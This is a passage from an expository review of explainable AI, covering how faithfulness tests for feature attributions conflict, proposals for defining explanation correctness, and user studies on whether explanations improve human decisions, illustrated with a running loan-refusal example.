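Conflicting explanations can be a sign that a decision needs a closer look, but the reviewer then has to find out which of them, if either, describes the model correctly. The reviewer can't check them against the true explanation, because anyone who had it would not need the others. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this a "paradox of explanation evaluation". Researchers usually avoid this problem by changing the input and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies. They have devised many such tests, and the tests can conflict just as the explanations do.

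### Removing the reasons, or keeping only them

Let s(x) be the model's score for a case x, where a higher score means more support for the decision. Let R be the set of features that an explanation names as the most important. To remove a feature, the tester replaces it with a neutral value, such as its reference value, or deletes it if it is a word. Two tests then need only a subtraction:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

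sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness means that the score depends on the named features. Sufficiency is confusingly named, because a low value is better. A low value means that the named features alone produce almost the same score.

Deletion and insertion curves repeat these steps for lists of every length, from no features to all M of them:

deletion = average of s(x without the top k features), for k = 0, 1, …, M

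insertion = average of s(x with only the top k features), for k = 0, 1, …, M

A good ranking makes the score fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so deletion should be low and insertion high.

Infidelity, one of the measures by which Decker and colleagues weighted explanation methods, also uses the sizes of the attributions φ. For a range of changes I to the input, it is the mean squared error of the predicted changes in score:

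infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

All five tests can be worked out by hand for the refused loan, whose score is 4hu + 3d + 2.5q. The table compares the results of changing one factor at a time, (4, 4, 3, 2.5), with the Shapley values, (2, 2, 3, 2.5). Infidelity is again calculated using the four single corrections as the changes.

| Test | Better if | One factor at a time | Shapley values |
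|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Low | 0 | 2 |
| Comprehensiveness, one reason | High | 4 | 3 |
| Comprehensiveness, two reasons | High | 4 | 5.5 |
| Sufficiency, one reason | Low | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Sufficiency, two reasons | Low | 5.5 | 4 |
| Deletion | Low | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Insertion | High | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Suppose the notice has room for one reason. The one-at-a-time method selects short history (or high utilisation, which gives the same results), while delinquency has the highest Shapley value. Removing short history lowers the score by 4 and removing delinquency lowers it by 3, so short history does better on comprehensiveness. But short history adds nothing without high utilisation, whereas delinquency adds 3 points by itself, so delinquency does better on sufficiency. If the notice has room for a second reason, the comprehensiveness result reverses.

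The Shapley values do better in five of the seven rows, but someone who wants to know which single correction would lower the score most needs only the second row.

Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and three explanations of its output. Each of three tests (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) ranks a different explanation best. No feature ever lowers the model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely.

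A single ranking may not even contain the best set of features at every size. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the ranking with the best insertion curve contains them all if the best n features are always among the best n + 1. The loan doesn't meet this condition. The best two factors to keep are delinquency and inquiries, which score 5.5 together, but the best three are short history, high utilisation and delinquency, which score 7 without inquiries.

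Tests with the same name can also differ. Møller and colleagues' formula for the deletion curve removes the *least* important features first. If the replacement values are the same, this is the insertion curve in reverse and can't conflict with it, whereas the usual deletion curve, which removes the most important features first, can. They also train a network to produce explanations with good insertion curves. This is sensible if insertion measures what the user cares about, but the network's good insertion scores aren't independent evidence that its explanations are right.

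### How far the tests conflict in practice

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, looked for such conflicts on one artificial and four public datasets. The researchers, who work at the bank Capital One, ran Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients with four references each. They added a set of random numbers as a control and ranked the 13 results by three measures:

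- *Prediction gap* is the average of |f(x) − f(x̃)|, where f is the model's output and x̃ is the case after random changes to its top k features.
- *Ablation* records how the model's performance falls as the tester alters features in order of importance.
- *Bottleneck distance* compares the overall pattern of a method's explanations with the patterns of the other methods. It requires no changes to the input, but it rewards conformity, so if most of the candidates are poor, a poor one will probably win.

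The researchers found "little consensus" among the three rankings, but their list of top-ranked explanations supports a milder conclusion. Prediction gap and ablation gave the same top three, in the same order, on all five datasets. Bottleneck distance gave different ones, which is unsurprising because it measures similarity.

However, the prediction gap depended heavily on its settings. For Integrated Gradients on a dataset of spam emails, the best reference changed as k increased, first at 12 features and again at 42. With one kind of random change, the random control ranked above explanations that used the median as their reference.

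Other comparisons have found more conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the explanation method that did best on one test often did worst on another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two tests of faithfulness to explanations written by language models. On one dataset, the tests gave conflicting results in 48% of cases, averaged over four models.

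### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing features can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network may misclassify a photograph with most of its pixels blanked out just because it wasn't trained on such images. In that case, a fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the missing pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered pictures are unfamiliar to it. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with a constant value cut a network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Lost information therefore accounted for only about 13 points of the 76-point drop, and the rest came from the first network's unfamiliarity with altered pictures.

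Their remedy is called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the explanation method under test.
2. Replace the top t% in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, five times over.
4. Compare its accuracy with the accuracy after removing pixels at random.

ROAR score = accuracy on the original pictures − accuracy after removing the top t% and retraining

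They first tried the idea on artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

On three large image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a gradient variant called guided backpropagation did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, did far better than random removal.

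Retraining creates its own difficulties, because the new network is not the one the user wants explained. Suppose a bank's data contains income in two identical columns, and its model reads only the first. An explanation that names the first column is correct. But after that column is removed, a retrained model can use the second and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation scores 0. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can hide a loss of information, so they test at several levels of removal. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such tests, adds that ROAR measures the average usefulness of the features a method selects. ROAR doesn't assess individual explanations, so an applicant could not use it to decide which of two notices to believe.

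Cai and colleagues found another way for information to survive. Suppose tufted ears appear in most pictures of lynxes and a few of cats. ROAR removes the ears from the lynx pictures, where they count towards "lynx", but leaves them in the cat pictures, where they have a negative attribution because they count *against* "cat". A retrained network can then learn that tufted ears mean "cat", and its high accuracy makes the explanations look worse than they were.

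Cai and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. In their small experiments, Integrated Gradients did worse than random under ROAR but better than the other methods under the reversed test. They count this result in the new test's favour because theory had led them to expect Integrated Gradients to do best. This is weak support, since it assumes that the method works, which is what the test is meant to check. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, and found that it hardly distinguished one method from another. In Cai and colleagues' version, Integrated Gradients did no better than chance on one larger network.

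The order of removal also matters in tests that don't retrain the model. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), methods that do well when testers remove the most important features first tend to do badly when testers remove the least important first.

Blanking out the part of an image that a method highlights can still leave clues about what was there. If a method highlights a bird and the tester paints it grey, the grey patch still has the shape of a bird. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) calls this "class information leakage". According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), ROAR and a variant designed to prevent such leaks also have a persistent bias related to the blurriness of heat maps. *F-Fidelity* (2024) discusses a compromise that avoids retraining and removes only a limited, randomly chosen part of the features, so that the altered inputs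 stay closer to the originals.

None of this affects the loan table, because each of the 16 combinations of the four factors could be a real applicant. The tests conflict there even though every input is realistic and every score is exact.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by setting up a case in which they know what a good explanation should do. The best-known attempt, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same and looked like the output of an edge detector.

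The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but later critics showed that its results are easy to over-interpret. In 2021 Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that some of the failures came from the choice of pictures and tasks rather than from the methods. Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that meaningless random maps pass easily because they change each time they are generated. They also found that parts of the network with strong activity often remain influential after the layers above them are randomised. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its old pattern, but the test penalises it for doing so.

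One can also plant an answer to check the tests themselves. Chan, Kong and Liang define the *diagnosticity* of a test in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022):

diagnosticity = P(test rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

A test that chose at random would score 0.5. Applying the definition requires pairs in which one explanation is already known to be more faithful than the other. Chan and colleagues used random explanations as the less faithful ones.

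Barr and colleagues ran a similar test on a logistic regression, whose true contributions they could calculate. They shuffled the correct explanations so that a growing share of people had somebody else's. Scores on a valid measure should get steadily worse as this share grows, but only ablation scores did. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until they had shuffled more than half of the explanations, and the prediction gap didn't move consistently in one direction.

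This counts in favour of ablation. However, recognising a random explanation, or another person's, is much easier than choosing between two notices that are both based on the applicant's own data.

### An age effect that predicts nothing

Artificial data can also show that a "known answer" depends on the question. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues mention a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age (*Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2024, revised April 2026). Blood pressure rises with age, so a model has to allow for age to interpret blood pressure properly.

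In a simple version, a blood pressure reading P is the sum of a disease effect Y and an unrelated age effect A. A model can recover the disease effect exactly:

s = P − A = (Y + A) − A = Y

Suppose a patient's reading of 5 is the sum of a disease effect of 2 and an age effect of 3. Compared with a reference of 0, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and changing one factor at a time all attribute 5 to the reading and −3 to age. A doctor might conclude that age protects against the disease, although age is unrelated to it in these data. Statisticians call age a *suppressor* here, meaning a feature that improves predictions only by removing noise from another feature.

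The faithfulness tests don't detect this misreading. If the tester sets age to 0, the score rises from 2 to 5, as the attribution of −3 predicts, so the infidelity is 0. Setting age to 0 also makes the predictions worse, so age looks important on removal tests.

The −3 describes the model correctly, because the model does subtract age, and an explanation that assigned 0 to age would misdescribe the formula. But −3 is misleading about the disease. Marking it as wrong in a benchmark therefore assumes that the user is asking about the disease. Three recent proposals treat this kind of ambiguity differently.

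### Define the problem first

Haufe and colleagues think that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing an algorithm, calling its output an explanation and only then looking for uses. These researchers therefore define the problem to fit the method, and users draw conclusions that the method doesn't justify.

Under one proposal, researchers would start with what the user needs to know, turn it into a formal requirement, and design a method to meet it. They would then analyse the method mathematically and check it on data with known answers. Only then would they improve secondary qualities such as robustness.

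Their main example of a requirement is the *statistical association property*, which lets a method assign importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with what the model is meant to predict. The attributions in the age example violate this property, and in general so do LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations. A method called Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each feature separately, satisfies it in their examples. In the age example, Pattern would give age an importance of 0, because the output P − A doesn't vary with age across patients.

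The researchers consider this property necessary for several common purposes, such as checking a model against a doctor's knowledge or looking for new causes of disease. It is less suitable for an auditor who asks only whether age enters the formula. They accept that different needs can call for different notions of correctness, and give the example of a developer who wants to find unused inputs. They also concede that nobody can formally prove that a requirement captures what users meant, and recommend seeking agreement among people from different disciplines.

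Synthetic benchmarks can show that a method fails a stated requirement. For example, researchers have added artificial lesions to brain scans, so they know which areas distinguish the groups of scans. But such benchmarks can't cover everything that happens in real data, so passing them is only partial evidence that a method works there.

### Causal questions with true answers

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, makes the stronger claim that explanations do have a ground truth, which is the causal model of the system. A causal model contains an equation for each variable, showing how its causes determine it, and the probabilities of the outside influences. One can use it to calculate what would happen if someone changed a variable, or what would have happened in a particular case if that variable had been different.

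Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two concern how the data came about, two concern how the model works, and two concern why the model made a particular decision and what would have changed that decision. He proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six under standard assumptions, including no unmeasured common causes. He also proves that any other causal model gets at least one of them wrong. The second proof assumes that any two causal models differ in their answer to at least one of the six questions, so the conclusion follows almost directly.

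For the blood pressure model, this approach distinguishes between entering a higher age and the patient actually getting older, which the number −3 does not. The score falls if someone enters a higher age and leaves the reading alone, but it stays the same if the patient gets older, because the reading rises too.

Borrowers also need to distinguish between changing an input in the formula and changing it in real life. An applicant with a short history, high utilisation and delinquency, but no inquiries, has a risk score of 7. Setting utilisation to 0 in the formula lowers the score to 3. But if the applicant lowers utilisation by applying for a second credit card, the application adds an inquiry, and the score falls only to 5.5. An explanation calculated from the formula alone therefore overstates the benefit of lowering utilisation this way.

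If people can alter a feature directly, they can compare its attribution score with the effect of the change. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) made this comparison for 116 features inside a language model. In tests with a linear classifier, the correlation between SHAP's scores and the measured effects was about 0.26 for size and indistinguishable from zero for direction.

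Karimi admits that the true causal model of the world is rarely available and that his proposal replaces one hard problem with another. He compares it to the best possible classifier, which statisticians use as a standard although they can rarely build it.

A more serious difficulty arises when the causal model *is* available. The loan formula completely describes how the four entries produce the score, so anyone can calculate the effect of changing them. Yet it supports both notices. Karimi could correctly reply that the notices answer different causal questions, each with a true answer, but that leaves open which question to answer in a notice with room for two reasons.

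### Let the use decide

Shanklin and colleagues address that remaining choice by arguing that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement. A statement can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of reasons doesn't make one by itself. Listing "short history" as a reason for a refusal could mean that the refusal depended on it, or that it was enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second.

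They describe a test by three choices: the *comparisons* to make, the *scoring* of the model's response to each, and the *aggregation* of those scores into one number. In symbols,

faithfulness = 𝒜 over ω of ℓ(ω)

where ω is a comparison, ℓ scores it and 𝒜 combines the results. They express eight existing tests in this form, including these:

| Test | Comparisons | Scoring | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
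| Infidelity | The case after each chosen change | Squared error of the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | The case without the named features | Fall in the score | Mean of one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The case with only the named features | Fall in the score, with a minus sign | Mean of one comparison |
| Insertion | The case with only the top k features, for each k | The score itself | Mean |
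| Faithfulness correlation | The case without a random set of features | Fall in the score, paired with the sum of the set's attributions | Correlation |

(The minus signs make higher results better throughout. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the input.)

In the loan table, the conflict comes from the choice of test, because all the numbers are exact and all concern the same model's behaviour. The researchers distinguish this from conflicts in which people disagree about what faithfulness is, or agree on what to measure but measure it imprecisely.

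They justify such a choice by looking at what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. Even a well-understood use, such as credit notices, may not settle every part of the test.

The scheme also makes it easier to see when a test is biased towards a method. The researchers prove that, for notices of a fixed length, choosing reasons by Shapley value always gives the best result on one form of faithfulness correlation. A bank that chose reasons this way could truthfully report that its notices came out best on a faithfulness test, even though its method guaranteed that result. Someone without a stake in the result therefore has to review the choice of test, or a bank could pick a convenient test as easily as a convenient explanation.

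The eight tests also use only the model's scores, so none of them would show that age is unrelated to the disease. As Haufe and colleagues argue, a doctor who wants to learn about the disease also needs information about the data.

### What evidence would favour each account

All three proposals require someone to state the question before a test can answer it. A test can then show that a particular claim is false. For example, if a notice means that correcting delinquency alone would get the applicant the loan, a single run of the model is enough to refute it. The proposals differ in where the question should come from and what one needs to know to answer it. So far, the support for them consists mainly of proofs, small examples and artificial data.

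Haufe and colleagues' approach would gain support if methods built to a formal requirement led people to fewer false conclusions than LIME or SHAP did, on real data as well as artificial data. For instance, researchers could use both kinds of method to pick out possible causes of a disease, then see which of those causes later experiments confirmed. The approach would lose support if the experts writing the requirements could not agree on them, or if methods that did well on benchmarks did not do well in practice.

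Karimi's view would be best supported if independent teams built causal models of the same system, gave the same explanations, and correctly predicted the effects of interventions. Explanations based on approximate causal models would also have to keep working when circumstances changed, as he expects. If teams with the same, correct causal model still chose different explanations, that would suggest causal knowledge isn't enough, and the loan is a small example of this.

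On Shanklin and colleagues' account, most of the conflict between tests should disappear once people fix the comparisons, scoring and aggregation. One could check this by giving several auditors the same model and purpose and asking each to design a test. If they made similar choices for reasons they could defend, the purpose would be enough to settle how to test the explanations. It would not be enough if informed auditors kept choosing tests that favoured opposite explanations. The researchers' own study of credit notices gives a mixed result, because the purpose narrowed the choice of reference but not the treatment of joint effects.

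## Whether explanations help people, and what conflicting ones do to them

Suppose that informed auditors agreed on a test and the bank's notices passed it. A refused applicant might still misread the notice, or feel reassured by it and do nothing. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help, and they measure at least four outcomes:

- *Understanding* is whether a user can predict what the model will do. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), for example, people had to predict the performance of a system that answers questions about pictures.
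- *Decision accuracy* is whether people decide better with the explanation than without it.
- *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.
- *Satisfaction*, in a broad sense, covers how much people like an explanation, how far they say they trust the system and how confident they feel.

An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged, or make them worse.

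### More confident but no more accurate

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices, in which one panel of a pattern is missing. People answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either a heat map or a written rationale from a language model.

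| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, and the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. (The explanation always came last, when people had already had one chance to revise their answer, so it had less room to help.)

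Their best-known result comes from a second experiment, in which separate groups of 20 people got different kinds of help with ten puzzles. The AI was right about six and wrong about four. People who read a written explanation caught 16.2% of the AI's errors (about 13 of 80), meaning they rejected its answer and chose the correct one. People who instead saw the probability the AI gave each possible answer caught 37.5% (30 of 80).

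These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Across the four kinds of AI support, the differences in errors caught fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The two groups also had different AIs, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, giving the answers that came with written explanations and DCNet, a network for solving such puzzles, supplying the probabilities. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was called "The Persuasion Paradox", and the researchers removed the word "persuasion" when they revised it in August 2026.

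Catching errors is also only half of appropriate reliance. The people with written explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers, 84.2% against 75.8%. Overall accuracy depends on both:

accuracy = (share of AI answers that are right × share of those accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of those caught)

With an AI that is right 60% of the time, this gives 57.0% for written explanations and 60.5% for probabilities. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, written explanations would give the higher figure once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

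In a third experiment, 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time, but this time all four groups got their answers from the same model, ChatGPT-5.

| Help with the law questions | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
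| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the people who saw the AI's written explanations did best on every measure and were the only group to beat the AI, but they still missed more than half of its errors. (The paper prints the same test statistic for errors caught and for accuracy, so one is probably a misprint, but the percentages are consistent with each other.)

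### Whether the reader can check it

One possible reason for the difference is that readers can check an explanation of a law question against the text. As SmarterArticles points out, someone told that an argument confuses correlation with causation can reread the passage to see whether it does. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, and the reader has to turn those words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this reason, because they changed the task, the AI and the style of explanation at the same time.

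The idea fits earlier work. SmarterArticles summarises five studies from 2023 by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so explanations that make checking no easier are unlikely to help.

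Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations and links to sources help people judge a language model's answers, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment, 308 people answered hard factual questions with the help of a model that was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the model's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but it also raised agreement with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Adding links to sources instead raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people's accuracy was 44.5% with neither, 47.7% with explanations and 52.6% with sources. Sources might have helped more if more people had used them, since 189 of the 308 never clicked on one.

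Expertise may also matter. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia tested several forms of explanation for diagnosing skin disease. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* appears to describe the same study. Non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise its mistakes.

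Most of the written explanations in these experiments were arguments for an answer, not necessarily accounts of how the AI reached it, a distinction Kim and colleagues also make. A good argument can help someone check an answer even if the model reached it another way. The results are therefore only weak evidence about whether a faithful account of the model, such as a list of Shapley values, would help.

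### Radiologists with three kinds of advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on a task close to their real work. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others had advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

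Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, 9.7 points more often than those with the list, and 7.2 points more often than those with the short answer.

Part of this advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases when it explained step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. When it gave a list, the first item was correct in 65% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect of the step-by-step explanations when they looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. But the explanations still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct.

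The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the list's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it 63 to 80% of the time. They accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with a step-by-step explanation and 25 to 31% of the time with a short answer. Compared with the short-answer group, the step-by-step group mainly did better at accepting correct diagnoses.

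In an older experiment (reported by Medical Xpress, 2023), radiologists outlined brain tumours 690 times in all, with machine learning systems of varying quality. Explanations improved what the radiologists learned from the systems and kept them from learning false information from poor ones.

### Hundreds of experiments at once

Single experiments vary so much that it helps to pool them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Their measure, Hedges' g, is roughly

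g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that may explain why people using an AI can do worse than the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

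Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's newer analysis (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, and AI agents did most of the searching and reading. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

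That is the most favorable result for explanations in either analysis, but it doesn't establish that the explanations caused the gain. Experiments with explanations may also have had stronger AIs or easier tasks. The researchers call the finding exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Some experiments that varied only the explanation found little benefit. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), for example, the AI's predictions tended to help people decide, but adding explanations did not help them further.

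### What people like and what they trust

In a survey of patients described in Refractor's *AI in Health*, 70.2% wanted medical AI that showed its steps, even if it was somewhat less accurate. But explanations can raise trust without raising understanding. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people gave a system higher trust scores when it gave explanations, whether in pictures, rules or prose. Their ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not show the same increase.

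Other experiments found no such effect. In one, described in *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI that explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found that average confidence ranged from 5.70 to 5.78 out of 7 across the three groups. Self-reported reliance did not differ significantly either.

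Results for counterfactual explanations are just as mixed:

- In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on the AI more when a counterfactual gave a range of values, but not significantly more when it gave a single value. The effect of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid important features.
- In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactuals raised scores from 2.39 to 2.84 out of 4 among people who thought the AI was not very accurate. People who thought it highly accurate did slightly worse afterwards, which the paper puts down to overreliance.
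- In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people were slightly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with no explanation, and less satisfied with causal explanations than with none.

People's reports may also differ from their behavior. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), users of a highly accurate classifier reported similar trust whether its explanations were faithful or random, but they followed its advice more often when the explanations were faithful. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study involving loan applications, one participant called the explanation "very helpful but hard to trust".

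Preferences would therefore be a poor way to choose between the bank's two notices. In both healthcare studies in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), participants trusted explanations from Occlusion-1, which considers one feature at a time, more than SHAP charts. Applicants who shared that preference would favour the notice that names history and utilisation, although the other is equally accurate.

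### When people see a conflict

It is hard to find experiments that show ordinary users two conflicting attributions of one decision and then measure how well those users decide. Bove and colleagues say such conflicts confuse people, citing two user studies, by Okeson and colleagues (2021) and by Krishna and colleagues. The Krishna study recorded which explanation people chose to rely on, but not whether the conflict led them to worse decisions. When models conflict, the question of which of many equally good, readable models to show users is "largely unexplored", according to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025).

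The nearest controlled experiment is about two models that reach opposite conclusions. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to decide whether each of 20 hotel reviews was real or fake. All of them saw the prediction of one model, which was right about 12 of the reviews. They were in four groups:

1. One group saw only the prediction.
2. Another also saw an explanation, in which LIME highlighted the words that supported the prediction.
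3. A third saw that explanation, the opposite prediction of a second model, and the words that supported *that* prediction. Reingold and colleagues call this a *dissenting explanation*.
4. The last group saw the words for and against the prediction according to the first model alone.

The study measured overreliance as how often people agreed with the first model when it was wrong. Overreliance was significantly lower with a dissenting explanation than with a single explanation (p < .001), while overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who saw the dissent also reported less trust in the AI, so a researcher who had measured only trust might have counted the dissent as a failure.

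However, the dissent didn't make people better at telling real reviews from fake ones. If people catch more of the model's errors but are no more accurate overall, they must also reject one more correct prediction for each extra error they catch. A later group of 45 people who had no AI were right 61% of the time, about as often as the model. People who saw the dissent agreed with the model about as often as this group did, so they seem to have gone back to their own judgement. That is reasonable when two AIs disagree and neither gives proof that it is right. With a more accurate model, doing so could have made them less accurate.

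It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed. No group saw the second model's prediction without its explanation, so learning that another model disagreed may have been enough to reduce over-reliance. The group that saw evidence for and against from a single model over-relied on it more than the group that saw the dissent (p = .009). This matters for the loan because both notices explain the same refusal, so an applicant who received both would have two lists of reasons but no second opinion on the decision.

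Kim and colleagues have some evidence on how people respond when a single explanation contradicts itself. For example, their language model said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave population figures that put the share closer to half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. However, the researchers did not plan the contradictions, which occurred in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those questions may have differed in other ways. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so nobody knows whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

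Conflicting advice can also affect people in ways that have little to do with who is right. Madanay et al. (2025) studied how patients react when a radiologist disagrees with an AI. Patients may lose confidence in a radiologist who recommends less testing than the AI, but not necessarily in one who recommends more. Their reactions may depend partly on whether they generally prefer more or less medical care.

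### From disagreement to harm

Conflicting post-hoc explanations may or may not harm the people who receive them, depending on how many explanations a person sees and what the person can check. Critics of post-hoc explanations sometimes infer harm from the disagreement alone.

Most refused applicants see only one explanation, so they never learn of a conflict that could confuse them, but the bank's choice of explanation can still mislead them. *How do I fool you?* (2019) found that domain experts' trust in the same model seemed to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. People also don't reliably notice poor explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages with a model's help, and even random explanations did not significantly lower their trust in its predictions. These results support the worry about providers who select explanations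 to suit themselves. But both experiments used explanations designed to be misleading or faulty, so they don't measure the harm from ordinary differences between, say, LIME and SHAP.

People who see several explanations may trust the system less, which hurts them if the system is right and helps them if it is wrong. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) suggests measuring how similar two explanations are and combining them if they are similar enough. This would spare users some confusion but also make them miss a possible warning.

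Seeing both notices would probably help the loan applicant whose record shows high utilisation because of a clerical error, since one notice names utilisation and the applicant can check it against a credit card statement. An applicant with a correct record would get four reasons without knowing which to act on, and might spend months clearing up a delinquency only for the bank to refuse again. Neither applicant could tell from the notices whether the model had used something that both notices left out, such as gender.

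Researchers could test this by planting errors in some fictional credit records and giving participants one notice, the other, or both. They could then count how many errors participants found and how many participants chose a correction that would get the loan approved. If people with both notices did worse on both measures, that would be direct evidence that visible disagreement does harm. If they found more errors but chose worse corrections, a lender would have reason to show both notices to people checking their records and a single counterfactual to people deciding what to change.

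## Whether other kinds of explanation escape the problem

A bank that wanted to avoid conflicting notices could give up post-hoc attributions and instead switch to a model simple enough to read, ask a language model for its reasons, or trace the calculation inside a neural network. Each option offers something that a list of attributions does not, but people can still end up with several accounts of one decision.

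### Models people can read directly

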